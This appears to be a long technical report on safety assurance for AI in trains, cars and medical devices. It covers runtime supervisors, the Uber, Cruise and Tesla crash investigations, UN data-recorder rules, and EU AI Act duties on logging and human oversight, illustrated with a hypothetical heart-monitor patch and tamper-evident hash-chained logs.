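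Running one model on altered copies of its input protects against some causes of error better than others. A random fault in a memory chip is unlikely to corrupt two runs in the same way, so comparing them works well. Caro and colleagues also claim protection against the model's own inaccuracies, which is plausible for borderline detections that a little noise can change. If the training data contained no fallen trees, however, all three runs will probably miss a tree on the track and report that the track is clear. A second model trained on different data, or a radar, gives more independent evidence.

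The road-sign test can be used to measure this overlap directly. On its own, the first model would have misclassified 4,738 pictures. Its meta-classifier rejected 4,038 of these but accepted the other 700, or 15%, perhaps partly because both networks had learned from the same photographs. A project can likewise report, for every supervisor, the share of the model's dangerous errors that the supervisor accepted.

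Stricter thresholds reduce that share but cause more false alarms. In the road-sign test, the first model would have been right on 937 of the 3,533 pictures that the whole system refused. As with the delivery van's monitor, even a low rate per picture adds up. Ranjbar and colleagues describe INDRA, a monitor that applies the reconstruction principle to messages in a car's internal network. For many kinds of attack, it detected more than 80% of cases with a false alarm rate below 1%. That is a good result for a warning light, but if the monitor controlled the brakes and made ten checks a second, even a 0.5% rate would brake the car unnecessarily every 20 seconds on average.

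The decision function can require an alarm to persist for several pictures before it brakes, although the train then needs more distance to stop. It can also respond in proportion, for instance by slowing down in fog and stopping for a confirmed obstacle. The right response depends on the cause of the alarm, because slowing down can be enough in fog but does not protect the train from someone manipulating its camera. *Differentiating Adversial Attacks from Natural Sensory Anomalies in Object Detection*, a 2025 project paper listed by CORDIS, covers how to tell deliberate attacks from natural disturbances.

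### Timing on a shared computer

Supervisors also compete with the model for computing resources. If one run of the model takes 40 milliseconds (ms), three runs in sequence take 120 ms, which is too slow for a camera that delivers a picture every 100 ms. Running them in parallel helps, but they slow each other down because the processor cores and the graphics processor share memory. When one program reads large pictures, another has to wait, so a model that takes 40 ms alone may take 65 ms alongside its supervisors.

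*SAFEXPLAIN* (Abella, Perez and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers first configure the computer to make its timing as regular as possible, then use probabilistic timing analysis to handle the remaining variation. This analysis measures many runs and estimates a time that a run has only a very small probability of exceeding. At ten pictures a second, a one-in-a-million chance of missing the deadline on each run means a miss about every 28 hours, while a one-in-a-billion chance means one about every three years of continuous operation.

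The estimate can be badly wrong if the measurements miss a rare condition, such as two programs needing the same memory at once. *Detecting Low-Density Mixtures in High-Quantile Tails for pWCET Estimation*, a 2025 paper on CORDIS's list, addresses rare groups of slow runs that can go unnoticed among the others. The train will eventually miss a deadline, so it also needs a rule for that case, such as having an independent timer apply the brakes. The van has a similar rule for a lost radio signal.

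Separating the programs also lets engineers certify each application at the level its own task requires, an approach the BSC describes as mixed criticality. A passenger display on the same computer then needs less rigorous development than the decision function. This works only if the engineers can show that even a malfunctioning display cannot delay or corrupt the braking software.

### What assessors accepted, and the current guidance

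The project planned two reviews of its safety arguments, one by exida's certification experts and one by outside experts under contract. After 18 months, CORDIS reported that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the safety lifecycle positively, but it didn't name the entities or give their criteria. A positive assessment of a development process helps a company that wants to adopt it, but it isn't certification of a model, a computer or a train.

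Two guidance documents appeared during the project. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI in general, came out in January 2024, and India adopted an identical text that June as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024. Neither is binding by itself. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

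TR 5469 grades uses of AI by their influence on safety, from systems that make safety decisions automatically to those kept entirely separate from the safety function. SAFEXPLAIN's three degrees of authority follow the same idea. The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards are sufficient, additional methods can close the gap, or no adequate methods are known. SAFEXPLAIN's lifecycle annex and supervisors are in effect an attempt to bring deep learning into the second class. Whether they succeed for a particular train depends on that train's measured results.

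ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and on ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a fault, such as a network failing to detect a cyclist in low sun. Developers have to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, justify their data, assemble an assurance argument and monitor the system in service. SAFEXPLAIN offers material for several of these steps. For example, exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) describes how the intended function should work in specific road, rail and aerospace situations, which gives testers a starting list.

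Neither document sets a general limit on how many errors a supervisor may miss or how often it may stop a vehicle unnecessarily, so each project has to choose and defend its own limits. A railway company might require that the supervisors catch 95% of the images in which the deployed model misses an obstacle, and that they cause at most one unnecessary stop in 1,000 hours. Testers could check the first figure with staged obstacles on a closed track. To check the second, they would need about 3,000 hours of ordinary running without a false stop, which is roughly four months around the clock. They would have to start again if someone changed a threshold to prevent a false stop.

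## What vehicle records showed after three serious crashes

Tests with staged obstacles can measure how often a supervisor fails, but after a real crash, investigators depend on what the vehicle recorded and on who is willing to hand it over. Three crashes in the United States differ widely in both respects. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018 and left a detailed log. A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023 after its software misjudged a collision. A Tesla killed a woman in Florida in 2019, and the lawsuit over its Autopilot driver-assistance system has reached an appeals court.

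### Tempe, 2018: the log of a late response

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline based on the system's own data.

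The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following a lane.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Response to the object |
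|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
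| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and plan to slow down gradually |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was still roughly 110 metres away, but this was of little use because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. Each time it switched her between "vehicle" and "other", it was left with a single position, which is not enough to calculate a velocity, so it treated her as standing still. When a classification lasted long enough for a better prediction, the prediction was still wrong because the software assumed she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, when she was crossing it.

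The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The braking rules then added another second of delay. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard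 as it could to make the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds show how much these rules mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 8.4 metres per second squared, even if the brakes had worked instantly. The car could brake at about 9 on that road surface, according to the local police, but the software limited it to 7. Brakes need time to build up force, so a collision was probably unavoidable by then, though hard braking could have greatly reduced the impact speed.

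The car was about 50 metres from the collision point 2.6 seconds before impact. Braking within Uber's own limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop, including the distance covered while the braking gradually built up. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the collision without an emergency manoeuvre, provided the brakes responded within about 0.4 seconds.

The investigators could establish all of this without knowing why the classifier labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. But they needed the design rules as well as the log, because an entry such as "bicycle, static" reveals a fault only to someone who knows that the software has just discarded the bicycle's earlier positions.

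Uber later changed the software to keep those positions after a reclassification and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. A better understanding of the classifier might have helped engineers reduce how often it switched labels, but keeping the positions makes the switching less dangerous whatever its cause.

### Cameras, the operator and a second recorder

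The records also contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to Uber's tablet, which displayed the route, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her personal phone, from about 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The software alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to give her the real chance of avoiding harm that automotive controllability requires.

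Video from the forward camera could have misled investigators if it had been their only source. Herzberg becomes visible in it about 2 seconds before impact, which makes it look as if she appeared suddenly out of the dark. NTSB investigators visited the road at the same time of night and found visibility considerably better than in the video.

Uber supplied the data and prepared the playback that investigators used, so an independent check was valuable. Volvo's control modules had separately stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their data on the car's motion agreed with Uber's. But these modules did not record what Uber's software had detected, so investigators could not use them to confirm its classifications or predicted paths.

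Uber's system had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. Volvo simulated how that braking would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. It avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The results for those three also seem inconsistent with the system's stated capacity to reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian, since the car was travelling at almost 44 mph when the braking would have started. The simulation still supports the NTSB's finding that switching the system off removed a layer of protection, but it doesn't prove that Volvo's system would have saved Herzberg.

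### San Francisco, 2023: a mistaken state

On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. Luu's notes on the later investigation describe how the taxi stopped, then started moving again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres), but she survived.

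Koopman (2024) based a study of the crash on a two-part investigation that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote 109 pages, mainly about who at Cruise knew what and what they told others. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote an 86-page analysis of the technical causes, which Cruise released with redactions, so outsiders cannot check its findings as fully as those from Tempe.

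Exponent found three software errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. As a result, the car kept moving when it should have made an emergency stop.

Uber's software detected an emergency but did not brake immediately. Cruise's software had already stopped the car, and the dangerous decision was to move it again when it could have stayed stopped. ISO and IEC's rule that an uncertain state counts as unsafe would have helped in the Cruise crash. A car that has just hit a person and cannot determine where that person is should stay stopped until someone has checked.

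A wrong conclusion by the software is a different problem from a missing record. Suppose that after an impact a car stores "collision at the side, nobody nearby" together with pictures of a person falling in front of it. The record is complete, and an investigator can see from the pictures that the software was wrong. If the car stored only the conclusion, the investigator might believe it. If the storage failed at the moment of impact, the investigator could not tell whether the software had been right.

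Engineers can respond to a mistaken state with better detection or a more cautious rule about moving off, but a missing record also requires a different remedy, more reliable storage, which would not have helped the woman under the taxi. The record has to include both the sensor data and the software's conclusions, because investigators can only recognise a mistaken state by comparing the two.

Cruise had a record of what followed the first impact, but regulators did not receive all of it. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that Cruise tried to send regulators a 45-second video of the dragging. According to Quinn Emanuel, only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues".

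California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By Cruise's own account, one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. A technical fault may explain an incomplete video, but the company's representatives could simply have told regulators about the dragging. If regulators had received the data directly, they would have depended less on the video and on what the company told them.

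### Key Largo, 2019: evidence in a lawsuit

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages.

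The 33% is a judgement about responsibility and can't be read as a finding about the software. To trace Autopilot's part in the crash, an expert would need to know whether it was engaged, what it detected at the intersection, which warnings it gave and what McGee did with the pedals and steering wheel. Readers would need the trial record, not just the verdict, to learn where the car had stored such data, how experts recovered them and what each side said about access.

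Who holds the data matters more in a lawsuit than it did in Tempe, because the people who need the data are suing the company that designed the recorder. Modern cars can keep crash data in the airbag module, in the driving computer or, if the car transmitted them, on the manufacturer's servers. Whoever holds the wreck has the first two, but may need the manufacturer's tools to read them. The manufacturer controls the servers, so the people suing it have to request those data and may have no independent way to find out what exists. US law also bars the use of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over the same accident, so the parties have to prove the facts again from the underlying evidence.

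US District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. The same day, a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce asked the court to vacate the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises the coalition's objections, which include the size of the punitive damages and a supposed new duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

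Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to find for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the states want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

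### What the United Nations rules record

Rules can specify in advance what a car must record and how others can read it. United Nations rules cover two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder stores the car's motion and the state of its safety equipment around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) stores events that help establish whether a person or the system was driving, and newer rules add detailed data about the system's surroundings.

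*UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane. It requires the second kind of recorder. A broader regulation on automated driving systems (draft number 185) followed in 2026. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| UN rules | What the vehicle records | What triggers recording | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorders in cars and vans | The car's motion and safety equipment | A crash or similar event | Vehicle identity, location, driver, date and time; data for which the car has no working sensor |
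| Regulation No. 157 | Time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and failures | Each such event | Pictures and the objects that the system detected |
| Draft Regulation No. 185 | Time-stamped events, plus more detailed data over time, including pictures | For the detailed data: a collision, a severe failure or a fallback that the system starts itself | Detailed data about an error that sets off no trigger |

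The exclusions in the first row come from the text published by EUR-Lex. They protect privacy, but investigators need another source to link the data to a particular car, place and time. The same rules do not require manufacturers to add a sensor just to fill a gap in the record.

TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a May 2025 summary by a British transport research company, describes the triggers in the third row. It also explains that the simple events matter because liability in Great Britain can fall on the company responsible for the automated system, instead of the person on board, if the record confirms that the system was driving. An April 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, requires pictures from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The final June revision also changed the recording specifications, so manufacturers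 need to check these details against the final text.

The new regulation is not yet in force. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the treaty procedure, a notice from the United Nations (2026) on 30 July gave the countries involved six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

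### What the new recorder would catch

These UN regulations would not have applied to any of the three vehicles, because the United States is not a party to the treaty behind them. Autopilot would probably also fall outside the new regulation, since it assists a driver who must keep watching the road. The crashes are still useful for testing the recorder's design.

In Tempe, images from the last 7 seconds before impact would have covered everything from the first detection at 5.6 seconds, but only if the collision had triggered the recorder to save them. The Volvo's airbags did not deploy, and the car slowed only from 39 to 37 mph in the 0.7 seconds after impact. Its airbag system's threshold for sudden deceleration was a drop of 7 mph within one second. A recorder triggered by airbag deployment or sudden deceleration could therefore have failed to save the images of this collision, which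 killed a pedestrian.

The driving system's own collision detection could trigger recording instead, but the Cruise taxi misjudged its collision, and such an error could affect both the car's response and the record of it. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the associations of vehicle manufacturers and European parts suppliers, raises a similar problem with lorries and buses. It rejects three existing triggers, including sudden deceleration, as unreliable signs of a crash. It proposes supplementing the system's collision detection with an airbag signal or a new independent trigger. An independent trigger, such as a pressure sensor in the bumper, would make sense for cars too.

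The length of the recording also matters. Cruise's full video lasted 45 seconds, compared with the 14 seconds in the UN amendment. If a car stops and then moves off more than 7 seconds after an impact, the recording will not show the second movement unless something triggers another recording. A simple remedy would be to keep recording until someone confirms that the car may move.

CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that excessive data retention would needlessly raise the cost of cloud storage. This is a fair objection to keeping everything, but a weak one to keeping a longer recording of the few drives that end in a collision. If a car had eleven cameras, as Uber's did, and each took ten uncompressed 3-megabyte pictures a second, a 39-minute drive would produce about 770 gigabytes, while the 14 seconds around a crash would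 produce less than 5.

The data also have to survive the crash. By February 2026, the UN working group on recorders had agreed on wording for power and communication failures but not on fire-resistant storage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

The proposed guidance on data access, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, bears most directly on lawsuits. The data must be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether they are stored in the car or elsewhere. The car's own display must show when the system was switched on and off, but access to the exact times must be limited to protect personal data. A public standard would let an independent expert read the recorder without the manufacturer's tools, but it would not by itself determine who has the right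 to read it. Protecting the data from later alteration is a separate problem in log design.

### Replaying a decision

To replay a driving decision, engineers need more than the pictures and the model file, as the Tempe crash illustrates:

| What to keep | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Original sensor data with exact times | Uber's software gave priority to more recent detections, so a different order of arrival could change the classification |
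| Sensor calibration | Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier; other settings could shift an object into another lane |
| The software's memory at the starting point | Predictions depended on earlier positions |
| The deployed model, surrounding software and settings | The crash car ran version 2018.071.3pl, and Uber changed the relevant rules afterwards |
| The map and planned route | The car was already slowing for a right turn |
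| Random numbers and processor timing, where they affect results | A borderline detection may otherwise come out differently |
| The original outputs and commands | Without them, nobody can check that the replay matches what happened |

The software's memory is the easiest item to overlook. At 2.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the next lane, because it had kept the same classification since the previous entry. A replay started at that moment with an empty memory would treat the bicycle as new and predict that it would stay still, an error that the car did not make.

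A replay that matches the original outputs at every stage shows that the engineers have the right software and data. To investigate a cause, they have to change one thing and run the replay again. For example, they could keep Herzberg's earlier positions after each reclassification and see whether the software predicts her crossing in time. If the same change also improves predictions for many other recorded pedestrians, they have good evidence that discarding those positions contributed to the crash.

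Recorded sensor data stop being valid for testing new software once that software changes the car's movement. If the new software brakes 3 seconds before the original impact, the car soon falls behind its recorded position, and its cameras and lidar would produce different data. From then on, engineers need a simulation, with assumptions about the brakes, the sensors and the pedestrian. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). That claim is plausible, but Uber had an interest in the result and had revised the software after studying this crash. Good performance in crossings that the engineers had not seen would be stronger evidence.

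Even a perfect replay does not show why the classifier switched between labels. Engineers can run attribution methods on the replayed data, but they have to test any explanation by changing the input, as with the factory camera. Some newer driving models generate text explanations of their actions, which need the same test.

A crash may also have several causes. In Tempe, an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. Better path prediction might have prevented it, and so might Volvo's emergency braking. A replay can help show that each would have made a difference, but not which failure deserves the most blame.

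The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. The evidence for these factors came from the company's policies and practices. For example, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and sensor data from that night would not have shown why.

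## The European Union's duties on logging, information and human oversight

Uber and Cruise largely decided for themselves what their cars recorded. The European Union's AI Act gives the makers of some AI systems less freedom by requiring them to build in automatic logs, document the system, give users the information they need and make human oversight possible. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the original text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's scope and its most important dates in July 2026.

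A hypothetical heart monitor, worn as a patch on the chest, illustrates what the duties mean for an edge device. The patch measures the heart's electrical signal 250 times a second. Every 10 seconds, a small neural network on the patch classifies the rhythm as normal, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of a stroke), another abnormal rhythm, or unreadable. The patch sends alerts to the wearer's phone and keeps working when the phone is out of range.

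### When the monitor counts as high-risk

Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III (assessing creditworthiness, for example) or because of the product it belongs to. In the second case, the AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation, usually a "notified body", checks it before sale.

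The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is one of those laws, so whether the patch is high-risk depends mainly on what the manufacturer says it is for. A patch sold to joggers for counting heartbeats is not a medical device, and the product route does not apply. If the company sells a patch with the same network and chip to detect atrial fibrillation for a doctor's diagnosis, the MDR puts its software in class IIa or higher. Those classes require a notified body, so the patch is high-risk.

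The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". A system no longer qualifies if it is used only for convenience, optimisation or quality control and has no bearing on safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that adjusts the brightness of the patch's display would not count. A network that saves battery by deciding when to measure the heart probably would, because a failure could make the patch miss a dangerous rhythm. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

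Cars and aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, so the Act's duties on logging, information and oversight do not apply to them directly. These sectors already have their own approval systems, and the EU wants to add AI requirements without disrupting those systems. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for aviation, which is one reason for EASA's proposals. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

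Parliament's negotiators proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, but the final compromise left them in Section A, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The patch must therefore comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. That may change, because a separate Commission proposal, described in LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), would move medical devices to Section B.

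### The dates after the Omnibus

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which of the Act's duties it will limit where a product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III |
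| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for products in Annex I, including the patch |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply |

The EU postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 6 to 27. Articles 72 and 86 kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk is in the postponed sections, so the two articles probably have little practical effect yet.

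A further exemption lets a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a patch before August 2028 keep selling that patch without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid improving the network, because retraining it to miss fewer cases of atrial fibrillation could count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply. Patches intended for hospitals that are public authorities would have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

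### What the articles require

The Act divides these duties between the provider, who develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The table's middle column summarises the law, and its last column lists engineering choices the law does not specify.

| Provision | Legal duty | A reasonable choice for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation that covers purpose, versions, hardware, design choices, data, tests, limits and oversight | One file per release that links the deployed model to its training data and to tests on the patch itself |
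| Article 12 | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | One short record every 10 seconds |
| Article 13 | Instructions that let deployers interpret the output and use it properly | Error rates for each rhythm at rest and during exercise, and the meaning of every alert |
| Article 14 | A design that people can oversee effectively | The heart signal beside each alert, and a mode that records without classifying |
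| Article 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | A server copy with a fixed deletion date |
| Article 26 | Deployers follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor operation and keep the logs under their control for at least six months | A named nurse at the clinic who reviews alerts every day |
| Article 72 | Providers collect and analyse performance data after sale, following a written plan | A monthly comparison of alerts with cardiologists' diagnoses, separately for each model version |
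| Article 86 | An explanation for some people affected by a deployer's decision | Nothing, if the patch is high-risk only as a medical device |

None of these provisions requires a particular explanation method. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could offer heat maps, a readable model or the heart signal next to the classification. The signal is probably the best choice for cardiologists, because atrial fibrillation shows up as irregular gaps between beats, which they can check in seconds. The Act doesn't require interpretability in the narrow sense either, as long as deployers can interpret the results.

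The general duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, is that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Overseers must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, a requirement that *EU AI Act human oversight* calls unusual drafting for a regulation. They must be able to disregard an output and to stop the system in a safe state. Switching the patch off would leave the wearer with no monitoring at all, so a safer fallback keeps recording the signal for a doctor to read and tells the wearer that automatic alerts are off.

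The recital that accompanies Article 14 adds that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in limits they cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). On the patch, a few lines of ordinary code could raise an alarm whenever the heart rate stays above 180 beats a minute at rest, regardless of the network's output. ISO/IEC's specification on controllability covers the technical side of such interventions.

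The division of duties between provider and deployer leaves a gap when people use a system privately. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If a clinic lends the patch to a patient, the clinic is the deployer and must monitor the patch's operation and keep the logs under the clinic's control. If the patient buys the same patch in a pharmacy, there may be no deployer. The provider's duty in Article 19 also covers only logs under the provider's control, so there may be no one legally required to keep a log that never leaves the patient's phone.

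The Omnibus also strengthened a duty relevant to one complaint in the interviews by Heyn and colleagues, that a supplier would not reveal how its model worked. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaking this duty can now lead to a fine, although most free and open-source components are exempt. A patch maker that buys its network from another company should use the agreement to obtain the test results, the file's fingerprint and advance notice of every change.

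### Choosing the contents of a log record

Article 12 requires logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The only list of minimum fields in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Providers of other systems have to work out the fields from the three purposes. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* infers a log of each inference (each time the model runs), unique identifiers for datasets, and a run number that lets engineers reconstruct how they built a model. These inferences are sensible, but the law does not state them.

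A record every 10 seconds lets a reviewer tell a normal heartbeat from a patch that has fallen off. Logging only changes of rhythm would take almost no space, but eight hours without a record could then mean either. At 64 bytes each, the 8,640 daily records take 0.55 MB, or 101 MB over 183 days. The raw signal, at 250 two-byte samples a second, would take 7.9 GB over the same period, or 78 times as much.

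The 64 bytes could hold the following:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 4 | Reveals missing records |
| Time | 6 | Links the record to symptoms and other events |
| Restart count and clock status | 2 | Shows how far to trust the time |
| Model fingerprint, shortened | 8 | Identifies the deployed model |
| Firmware version | 4 | Identifies the surrounding software |
| Settings version | 1 | Identifies the alert thresholds |
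| Rhythm and confidence | 2 | Records what the network concluded |
| Heart rate and signal quality | 2 | Helps separate a bad signal from a bad classification |
| Skin contact and battery | 2 | Shows the state of the patch |
| Alert shown or dismissed | 1 | Shows what the wearer saw and did |
| Chain value | 32 | Reveals later changes |

The log needs separate fields for the model and the firmware because either can change without the other. If a firmware update alters the filter that cleans the signal, the network receives different inputs even though its file is unchanged. The manufacturer also has to keep every model file for at least as long as any log that refers to it, or no one will be able to match the fingerprint in the log to a model file.

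Engineers cannot use these records to replay a decision, because the records do not contain the signal. If a wearer faints and the log shows "normal, confidence 0.94", nobody can tell whether the network was wrong. The patch can reduce this problem by keeping the last hour of raw signal, which takes 1.8 MB, and saving a one-minute clip of 30 KB when the wearer falls or presses a button. A 128 MB memory chip has room for the six-month log, the hour of raw signal and about four clips a day. One of the four should come from a random moment, because the network's missed cases trigger no alert.

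### Making changes visible

Someone may later want to change the log. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit might prefer "signal unreadable" to "normal", for example. The AI Act does not prescribe any particular protection for the logs, but a hash chain is a cheap one. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change in the data produces a completely different one. For each record, the patch calculates

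*h*ₖ = H( *h*ₖ₋₁ , *c*ₖ )

where *c*ₖ is the content of record *k*, *h*ₖ₋₁ is the chain value of the record before it, and H is a standard hash function, such as SHA-256, that produces 32 bytes. If someone alters record 5,000, its chain value no longer fits, and neither does any later one.

A person who controls the patch can alter a record and recalculate every chain value after it, so the patch should also sign the latest chain value once an hour with a private key that never leaves a protected part of its chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot create one. At 64 bytes each, hourly signatures add less than 0.3 MB in six months.

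The manufacturer writes the firmware, so it could still make the patch sign a false history. To guard against this, the patch can send each signed value to the clinic or another independent party as soon as it has a connection. The manufacturer then can't replace the history up to that point without producing a mismatch. The independent copy also reveals when records are missing from the end of the log. A chain alone doesn't reveal this, because the remaining records still fit together. These checks don't show that a record was true when the patch wrote it, since a loose electrode can produce a wrong record with a valid signature.

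The patch's timestamps also need protection, because an ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in a month without a connection. A wearer can also set the phone's clock wrong, and the patch might copy the error. The patch should use a counter that only runs forwards, and log every clock correction with the old time, the new time and the source. It should never change the times of earlier records. For stronger evidence of when a record was written, a server can send the patch a random number to include in its next record. This shows that the patch wrote the record after the server sent the number and before the server received the signed chain value.

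When the connection drops, the patch stores its records and sends them later. A month's backlog is about 17 MB, which takes under three minutes to send at 100 kilobytes a second. The patch should delete a record only after the server has confirmed receipt. If the memory fills up first, the patch has to overwrite its oldest records and log their numbers, so that investigators don't mistake the missing records for tampering.

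Testers can check all of this before sale by changing one record, removing ten, deleting the last day of records, setting the phone's clock back a week and keeping the patch offline for a month. The checking software should report each alteration but accept the month offline as genuine.

### Six months of someone's heart data

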